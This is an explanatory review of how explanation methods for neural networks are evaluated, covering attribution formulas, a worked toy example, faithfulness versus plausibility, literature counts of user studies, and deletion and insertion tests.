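# How explanations of neural networks are evaluated: faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people

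## What an explanation claims, and why looking at it is not enough

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers, and a large network has millions of them. An engineer can print every one and still not know why the network rejected a particular loan application. To help with this, an explanation method takes a trained model, and usually one input, and returns an account of the model's behaviour.

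Not every system needs an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of postal-code sorting, where nobody asks for reasons, either because mistakes do little harm or because people trust the system after long use. Explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a model. A bank may want its lending decisions to be fair but be unable to express fairness in a formula, and no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. If an explanation gives the model's actual reasons, a person can use it to check for whatever the written requirements left out.

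An explanation is most often an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The features are words in a text and pixels or patches in an image, where the numbers drawn over the picture make a heatmap, or saliency map. If $f$ is the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the input, then $f(x)$ is the output, such as the model's score for "dog". A contribution only makes sense against some alternative in which the feature is absent, so *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attributions relative to a baseline $x'$, the values that stand in for removed features. For images, the paper suggests a black picture as the baseline.

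### Five ways to score features

Gradient times input is the cheapest. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output moves when feature $i$ changes very slightly, and the method multiplies that slope by the feature's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope is the same everywhere between $x$ and zero, and it can be badly wrong when the slope changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the feature scores zero, even though it alone raised the output.

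Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by looking at slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The score for feature $i$ is the average slope of $f$ with respect to that feature along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, multiplied by the change in that feature from $x'$ to $x$. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

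Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

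Here $F$ is the set of all features, $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Most models cannot run with features missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which instead uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. Practical versions simplify further, for example by treating the features as independent. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software usually samples them.

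LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates a complicated model $f$ with a simple linear formula $g$. It makes many altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, runs $f$ on each copy, and fits $g$ to predict the outputs based on which pieces were present. Copies close to the original get more weight, through a function $\pi_x$, so the fit minimises $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ records which pieces copy $z$ kept. LIME limits the number of non-zero coefficients so that the result is short enough to read, and those coefficients are the attribution.

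*Grad-CAM* (2016) presents a method for producing a coarse map of the image regions that matter for a given class. It works only on networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Each pattern detector in the last such layer has its own map of where in the image it responded. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. Unlike integrated gradients or Shapley values, the result does not divide the output into shares that add up.

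### One small model, two attributions

A model small enough to work by hand shows how far these recipes can diverge. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

at the input $(1,1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0,0)$. The output is 5 and the baseline output is 0. The feature $x_1$ acts alone, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ act only as a pair: set either to zero and the whole term vanishes.

The slopes are $(3,\ 2x_3,\ 2x_2)$, which equal $(3,2,2)$ at this input. Every feature equals 1, so the gradient times input attribution is also $(3,2,2)$.

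For integrated gradients, the straight path runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha,\alpha)$, where the slopes are $(3,\ 2\alpha,\ 2\alpha)$. Since $\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1$, the attribution is $(3,1,1)$.

For Shapley values, $x_1$ adds 3 in every order. The feature $x_2$ adds 2 if $x_3$ is already present and 0 otherwise. Since $x_3$ comes before $x_2$ in three of the six possible orders, $x_2$ adds $\tfrac{3}{6} \times 2 = 1$ on average. The same calculation gives 1 for $x_3$.

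| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Gradient times input hands out 7 units of credit for an output of 5, but its score for $x_2$ correctly gives the effect of setting $x_2$ alone to zero. The output falls from 5 to 3, a drop of 2, which equals that score and is twice the score from the other two methods. Setting $x_2$ and $x_3$ to zero together also lowers the output by 2. This matches their combined score under the other two methods, $(3,1,1)$, and is half their combined score under gradient times input, $(3,2,2)$.

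LIME can give either result. If it fits its linear formula with equal weight on all eight combinations of present and absent features, the coefficients are $(3,1,1)$. If it puts nearly all the weight on the copies closest to the original, those with at most one feature missing, the coefficients approach $(3,2,2)$.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. If integrated gradients starts from $(0,1,0)$, where the output is also 0, the attribution becomes $(3,0,2)$. The feature $x_2$ gets no credit because it never changes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show the same effect on the model $x_1x_2$ and argue that both attributions are valid because they are answers to different comparison questions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero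 baseline, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and Shapley values split it equally. They call the choice between the two methods, one of which is their own, somewhat subjective.

### Faithful, convincing, useful

Someone who saw only the bars or colours of such an attribution would probably judge it by whether it looked sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this measures the wrong thing. They distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, how reasonable it looks to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a developer could attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. It would produce fluent, humanlike reasons, but nothing in the set-up would tie them to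 the classifier's computation.

A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, might take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it gives the judge no reason to doubt it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as how persuasive an explanation is, whether or not the model was correct, and concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

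Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot simply rate faithfulness directly, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. The small model above strengthens their point, since two attributions can be defended even when the entire formula is visible. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against answers that people supply in advance, since those answers record what the model *should* have used. Sundararajan and colleagues met this problem with a common test that measures how much of a heatmap falls inside a box drawn around the object. In their image of a cabbage butterfly, part of the attribution fell on the leaf. A network may well use the leaf, and the test would give a correct heatmap a lower score for showing that.

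An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and their decisions would improve. The explanations would still be unfaithful, because the highlights are chosen at random within each category. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful, and whether faithful explanations improve decisions is a separate empirical question.

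### Why a heatmap cannot show what went wrong

A classifier labels a photograph "dog", and an explanation method produces a heatmap of that decision. The model may be sound, relying on the dog, or flawed, relying on the grass behind it. The explanation method may be faithful, or it may point to the wrong place. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four combinations, which for this photograph are as follows.

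| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the dog | Heatmap on the dog. The viewer trusts the model, correctly. | Heatmap on the grass. The viewer may reject a good model. |
| Model relies on the grass | Heatmap on the grass. The viewer may blame the explanation method. | Heatmap can fall on the dog. The viewer trusts a bad model. |

The viewer sees a heatmap on either the dog or the grass, and each result has two possible causes. Judging by appearance leads reliably to the right conclusion only when both the model and the explanation work. Dembinsky and colleagues consider misplaced trust in a flawed model the more serious error. It is also harder to notice, because a heatmap on the dog gives viewers no reason to look further.

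Looking at an explanation can still help uncover a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. By the table's reasoning, this could have been a fault in LIME. But the training data point to the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The odd explanation gave a reason to check the training data, which a normal-looking one would not have done, and the check supported the suspicion with evidence from outside the explanation.

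Researchers presenting their own methods are in a weaker position to judge explanations than Ribeiro's reader, because they choose which examples to print and tend to see what they hope to see. Yet *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found that about one in three of the papers it reviewed used chosen examples as their only evidence.

### Testing without an answer key

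A trained network's true reasons for an output are usually unknown, so an explanation can't be compared with them directly. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to be indirect, and Jacovi and Goldberg find that these tests rest on three assumptions.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently has failed on at least one of them. The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation should change little when the input and output change little. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This assumption justifies the most popular kind of test, which deletes the highest-scoring features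 and checks whether the output changes.

None of these assumptions can be relied on in general. The term $2x_2x_3$ equals $(x_2+x_3)^2 - x_2^2 - x_3^2$ for every input, so two programs could compute it by different steps and always agree. The contributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ also depend on each other. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions without necessarily endorsing them, and add that such tests mostly serve to refute. A single counterexample shows that a method is not always faithful, and there will always be counterexamples, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, reporting that different indirect measures rest on different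 assumptions and can give different results.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned from empirical tests to axioms, because every test they could think of mixed up errors from the model, the attribution method, and the artificial inputs that the test itself created. Their axioms are mathematical properties that any reasonable attribution should have. One of them, completeness, rules out $(3,2,2)$ in the small model because it assumes that credit must add up. But someone who wants to know what happens when $x_2$ alone is missing has no reason to accept that assumption.

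### Three levels of evaluation

The standard framework for the purpose of an explanation also comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim. They complained that much of the field worked on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evidence instead.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with experts doing the real task. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the experimenter counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a demanding comparison between how much the explanation helps and how much one written by a human expert does. This type of evaluation provides the most direct evidence and is the most expensive.

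Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The experimenter might show participants two explanations and ask which is better, which comes close to measuring plausibility. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different answer. Answers to both simulation tasks can be checked against the model's behavior, so the results don't depend on which explanations participants prefer.

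Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It computes a proxy metric, a score that stands in for the explanation's quality, such as how few features it uses or how far the output falls when those features are removed. Proxy metrics take less time and money than experiments with people, and they suit methods that aren't ready for such experiments or settings where the experiments would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which proxies fit which real applications. Each experiment they list at this level assumes that someone has already shown, with human participants, that the thing being scored helps people understand.

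## What reviews of the literature found about evaluation practice

The most detailed review of how researchers evaluate explanations is by Nauta and colleagues. They searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020, in fields from computer vision to information retrieval, for papers with a word in the title starting with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". The search returned 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and other companion pieces left 494, of which 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model. Of these, 312 introduced a new method, and Nauta and colleagues read each one to see how its authors had tested the method.

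Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only selected examples as evidence. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% and a user study in 22%, and some papers had both. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so application-grounded evaluation appeared in about 5% of the papers, or roughly 16.

The 22% includes user studies of every kind, even those that only asked participants how satisfying or reasonable an explanation seemed. Some papers without measurements relied on mathematical proofs or claimed that the model was simple enough to need no test. Nauta and colleagues point out that even a transparent model can grow too large for a person to follow.

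Nauta and colleagues found that from 2016, the first year with enough papers to compare, the share of papers with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only chosen examples fell. The share with a user study stayed at around 20%. The number of papers that applied or compared existing methods without introducing a new one rose from one in 2017 to 29 in 2020. They also compared their results with older reviews. One found that 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples, and another, from 2018, found that 5% of papers evaluated and quantified their method. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation has become more extensive, but say their choice of conferences may explain part of the difference.

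*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still cites what appears to be the same 5% figure, but as the share of 381 papers that explicitly focused on evaluation. A paper can evaluate its method without making evaluation its focus, so the two versions don't mean the same thing. If the figure does come from the 2018 review, it is also eight years old.

The counts by Nauta and colleagues are reliable for a fairly narrow group of papers, those at major AI conferences that introduce a method and mention explanation or interpretation in the title. The title search would have missed *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients. The reviewers also skipped appendices, where authors sometimes put extra experiments. To check their consistency, two reviewers separately decided whether each of 81 papers belonged in the review,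 and they agreed on 68. The first reviewer had been unsure about most of those 81, so agreement on ordinary papers was probably higher. About half of the papers at the more application-oriented conferences relied on chosen examples alone, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation cannot be measured on a single scale. They drew twelve properties from earlier conceptual work and called them the Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". They grouped the properties by whether they concern the explanation's content, its presentation or its user.

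| Group | Property | Meaning | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model | Replace the model's trained numbers with random ones and check that the explanation changes |
| Content | Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behaviour | Give the model only the highlighted part of the input and check that its decision stays the same |
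| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Take two models that always give the same outputs and compare their explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Add slight noise to an input and compare the explanations before and after |
| Content | Contrastivity | It is specific to one outcome | Explain two different classes for one photograph and check that the heatmaps differ |
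| Content | Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand | Check whether each learned feature matches one labelled part of an animal, such as the beak |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short | Count the features or rules |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation are clear | Measure how closely computer-generated example images resemble real ones |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes accurate information about certainty | Mask features and check whether the stated uncertainty matches the changes in the output |
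| User | Context | It is relevant to the user's needs | Add up how hard it would be for a person to make the changes it suggests |
| User | Coherence | It agrees with what people already believe | Measure the overlap between a heatmap and a box that a person drew around the object |
| User | Controllability | The user can interact with it or correct it | Measure how much the explanation improves after the user gives feedback |

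Correctness is another name for faithfulness, coherence for plausibility, and continuity for stability. Completeness is a looser idea than the axiom of the same name. The test for context applies to explanations that suggest how to reverse a decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. Raising one's income by 5,000 is probably easier than raising it by 50,000, and becoming younger is impossible.

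An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another. For the small model $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, an explanation that listed only $x_1$, with a score of 3, would be compact and correct about $x_1$, but incomplete, because $x_1$ alone produces an output of 3 and the full input produces 5. Adding the other features would make the explanation more complete but less compact. Nauta and colleagues accept that no method is likely to do well on all twelve properties, and ask researchers to measure as many as possible so that the trade-offs are visible.

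Of the 181 papers that introduced a method and evaluated it quantitatively, 73 measured only one property, 56 measured two, 33 measured three and 19 measured more than three. None measured more than six.

The papers that measured a single property often chose coherence. For example, some score the overlap between a heatmap and a hand-drawn box, which measures the same thing as a person judging whether the heatmap looks sensible, even though it is quantitative. Coherence and completeness were both measured more often than correctness across all the quantitative evaluations, so the share of papers that measured faithfulness must have been well below 58%.

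### More than 400 metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues catalogued automatic metrics proposed by January 2025 in a framework called VXAI. A keyword search could not find these metrics directly, because researchers usually introduce them in papers about new explanation methods and have no shared vocabulary for naming them. The team therefore used databases mainly to find surveys, then followed the surveys' reference lists to the original papers. Of the 362 sources they kept, 317 came from reference lists, 39 from manual searching and recommendations, and only 6 from the database search itself.

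The sources contained more than 400 metrics, which the review sorts into 41 groups of similar ones. It then links each group to one or more of seven desiderata, the qualities that an explanation should have:

- *parsimony*: the explanation is short
- *plausibility*: it matches human expectations
- *coverage*: the method can explain every case
- *fidelity*: it reflects the model's actual reasoning
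- *continuity*: similar cases get similar explanations
- *consistency*: repeated runs give the same explanation
- *efficiency*: the method is fast and works on many kinds of model

Dembinsky and colleagues combine the correctness and completeness of the Co-12 into fidelity, reasoning that leaving out important features misrepresents the model just as including irrelevant ones does. They exclude composition, confidence, context and controllability. Their catalogue covers only metrics that work without people, and the one way they found to measure controllability involves users. They think context depends too much on particular users to be measured by a proxy, and they consider most of it covered by plausibility. These choices are sensible for a catalogue of automatic metrics, but context was the property that came closest to measuring whether an explanation matters to the person receiving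 it. Plausibility is a poor replacement because an explanation can match someone's expectations and be of no use to them.

Fidelity has received the most attention, with 21 of the 41 groups addressing it at least in part. The number of sources per group ranges from one, in eight groups, to 119, with a median of 5. Methods in the largest group compare explanations with a known answer. Those in the next largest, with 75 sources, change or remove features in the order the explanation ranks them. A group of methods for measuring the explanation's size has 51 sources.

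The 119 sources include artificial datasets, whose designers know which features matter, and ordinary datasets in which people have marked the features they consider important. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that human markings tend to measure plausibility, so the sources should not all be counted as tests of faithfulness.

VXAI also can't show how often researchers evaluate their explanations, because it includes papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one and leaves out papers that only used an existing metric. It does show that researchers have many metrics to choose from. Few of them come with a threshold for a good score, so a researcher can pick a metric that makes their method look good without breaking any agreed rule.

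Metric names are also inconsistent. In VXAI, "fidelity" means faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Nauta and colleagues use the word for agreement between the model's outputs and those of a simpler model that stands in for it, and stress that this is not correctness. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) examined eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found that papers used the same name for different metrics and different names for the same property. Papers also often reported scores without the conditions under which they are valid, and rarely discussed cases where metrics disagreed. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every new metric come with a standard form stating what it measures, when it fails, and how a method could score well without being better.

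### Why 22% and 0.7% can both appear in print

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported human evaluation in 0.7% of papers, far below the 22% reported by Nauta and colleagues. Working with a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI or machine learning. A second search narrowed these to 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found some form of human evaluation in 128 of the other 237. The 0.7% is these 128 papers divided by the original 18,254.

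If 22% of all 18,254 papers contained a user study, there would be about 4,000 such papers. The two reviews use different numerators and denominators to calculate the share of papers with user studies.

Suh and colleagues counted a paper as having a human evaluation only if its title or abstract contained certain phrases. Their search looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study", so an abstract that reported "a user study with 60 participants" would have matched only if it also contained one of the listed phrases. An abstract about radiologists or paid online workers could easily have matched nothing. Nauta and colleagues found user studies by reading the papers, but Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers that failed this second search.

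Suh and colleagues also divided by a much broader total. They counted every paper that matched their first search, whether or not it introduced an explanation method, while Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced one. Suh and colleagues recognise that some of the papers they counted may not need human evaluation, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, but they expect this to be rare. As a check, they assumed that the full set had the same share of off-topic papers as the 253, and the result stayed at about 0.7%. But a paper whose abstract mentions human evaluation is probably more likely than average to present an explanation method, so this correction is probably too small.

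Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would only raise the figure to 7%. That is true, but their data don't show that the error is at most tenfold. The 128 papers establish only a minimum, which doesn't support the title's claim that fewer than 1% of papers test explanations with people. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of the 18,254 papers in full would give a much better estimate.

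Reading the 237 relevant papers showed that 109 (46%) contained no human evaluation, even though their titles or abstracts used one of the phrases. Some compared explanations with labels supplied by people, or trained a model on human data. Others presented their method as explainable by design and therefore not in need of a test.

The 128 human evaluations were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many recruited college students to judge tools for pilots or doctors. Many just asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with one that was obviously worse, for example because it had grammatical errors. A paper could count as having a human evaluation without showing that the explanation helped anyone understand the model.

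### A recount by language model

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) urges the field to settle its definitions and goals before producing more methods. It reports a new count, covering 617 explainability papers published in 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the twelve conferences in the earlier review. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 17% proposed a new metric and 11% included a user study. Faithfulness was by far the most common kind of evaluation, and 56% of the papers claimed to test it.

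The earlier figure of 22% and the new figure of 11% come from counts that differ in too many ways to show that user studies have become half as common. The new count covers fewer conferences and includes papers that do not introduce a method. Research topics have also changed. Only 18% of the recent papers were about attributions and heatmaps, while 31% were about concept-based explanations, which describe a model through higher-level ideas such as "striped", and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to understand how networks work and do not promise to help users. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that their criticism is not mainly aimed at such research, but their count includes it. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

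The accuracy of the language model is a further problem. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Errors matter most for rare features such as user studies. If the language model wrongly reported a user study in just 5% of the papers without one, more than 40% of the user studies it counted would not exist. Any user studies it missed would lower the count instead.

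Both counts put user studies in a minority of papers at large machine learning conferences, and neither shows that the share is growing. The figure for faithfulness may reflect a real change, since coherence and completeness were the most common measurements before 2021. This figure also calls for some caution, because the language model recorded whether a paper claimed to test faithfulness, not whether the test was sound.

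Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in their own projects. Asked how they had evaluated the explanations, 15 said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 12 had used quantitative metrics and 4 had run a user study. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not checked it. Fifteen said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 of the 34 reported that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

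## Removing features and watching the output

Removal tests remove the features that an explanation scores highest and measure how the network's output changes. If a network labelled a photograph "dog" because of the dog, covering the dog should lower the network's output for "dog" more than covering a similar area of grass. Some removal tests use only the order of the feature scores, and others also use their sizes.

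### The test step by step

In its basic form the test has six steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record the output.
4. Replace the next feature as well, run the model again, and continue down the ranking.
5. Plot the outputs against the number of features removed, and reduce the curve to one number, usually an area.
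6. Repeat the procedure with the features in random order, to see how far the output falls whatever the ranking.

An early version, pixel flipping, switched single pixels of black-and-white images from one state to the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the squares with random colours, starting with the square that had the highest score. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares, their summary is the area over the perturbation curve:

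$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big] \right\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of squares replaced, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all the images. The AOPC is the average drop in the output over the course of the test, and a larger value is better. The scores affect it only by determining the order in which the squares are replaced.

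Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Because the replacement colours were random, they repeated the process ten times. They compared three kinds of heatmap. Sensitivity maps score a pixel by the size of its gradient, deconvolution runs the network's operations backwards from the output, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, but they argue that the test doesn't favour it, because the test doesn't use LRP's rule for dividing up the output.

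On the SUN397 image collection, removing squares in the order of the sensitivity map lowered the classifier's output less than removing them at random. On MIT Places, the same classifier's sensitivity maps did better than random order, at least in the first steps. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the classifier's training on MIT Places images, which left its gradients less reliable on photographs unlike those. Without the random order for comparison, the curve for the sensitivity map would have shown only that the output changed as squares were removed.

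The AOPC also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues trained a network on a set of small images, the AOPC of its heatmaps rose along with its accuracy. A method's score on one network is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on another, and methods should be compared on the same network.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The most familiar version of the test comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. In the deletion test, pixels disappear in order of importance, and the summary is the area under the curve of the class probability. If $h_i$ is the output after step $i$ of $n$, and straight lines join the points, the area is

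$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

A low area is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts with an image that has lost its detail and restores the pixels, most important first. It uses the same formula, but a high area is good. Both tests use only the order of the scores.

The three features of the model from the first section, $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, can be removed in six orders. Swapping $x_2$ and $x_3$ doesn't change the output, so three rows cover all six.

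| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 3, 3, 5 | 2.83 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.83 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 1.83 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 2.83 | 0, 0, 2, 5 | 1.50 |
| Average over all six | | 2.06 | | 2.06 |

Attributions score better on both tests when they rank $x_1$ first. Gradient times input gave $(3,2,2)$ and Shapley values gave $(3,1,1)$, so both rank $x_1$ first and tie the other two features. They produce the same curves and areas, so neither test can distinguish them. An attribution of $(100, 1, 0)$ would score just as well.

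Insertion adds the most important features first, and deletion usually removes them first, so the two tests run the model on different inputs. Insertion tests whether these features are enough to produce the output, and deletion tests whether the model still produces it without them. If deletion instead removes the least important features first, removing $x_3, x_2, x_1$ gives the same outputs as inserting $x_1, x_2, x_3$, in reverse. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) use this version in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* and derive a formula in which the insertion and deletion areas always add up to one, provided both use the same baseline.

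A single ranking can't always be best at every step. If the model is instead $3x_1 + 4x_2x_3$, the best single feature to restore is $x_1$, which gives an output of 3, but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$, which gives 4. A ranking that starts with $x_1$ can't have $x_2$ and $x_3$ as its first two features. Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the best insertion area picks out the best set of every size only if each best set contains the best set one feature smaller.

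Petsiuk and colleagues chose different baselines for the insertion and deletion tests. They start insertion from a blurred image because they found that restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, the classifier may classify an oval patch on a grey background as a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The baseline can change the result, partly by producing images unlike any the network has seen.

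They used these tests to compare existing methods with their own, RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average output on the copies where that pixel was left uncovered. On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.694 and 0.677. But RISE ran the model on 8,000 masked images per explanation and LIME on 1,000, so some of the gap may come from the extra computation. The results also don't include a random pixel order for comparison, so they don't show how much of each area is due to the ranking.

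*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), a later paper on another masking method, did include a random order for comparison. It reports insertion areas on 2,000 photographs under four conditions. Gradient times input scored below the random order in three of the four, with 0.194 against 0.233 in the first. So did occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the output. RISE scored highest in all four.

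The same paper considers insertion less relevant than deletion. The first few steps strongly influence both scores, and those steps use images close to the original in deletion but close to the baseline in insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) makes the same argument and adds that insertion rewards spread-out heatmaps, which restore more of the secondary evidence early on. The argument is reasonable because an explanation concerns the model's behaviour on the original photograph. But each paper was introducing its own method, and in both papers the rival method RISE did well on insertion.

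Researchers also stop the test at different points. Most remove every pixel, but according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. An area calculated over the first 3.6% of pixels measures how well a method finds the few most important ones, and it can't be compared with an area calculated over the whole image.

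### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, an explanation is often a rationale, a set of words or sentences without scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages, and proposed two measures of faithfulness that don't depend on those markings. If $m(x)_j$ is the model's probability for the class it chose and $r$ is the rationale, then

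$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so despite its name it should be low. A negative value of either means that the model became more confident with less text.

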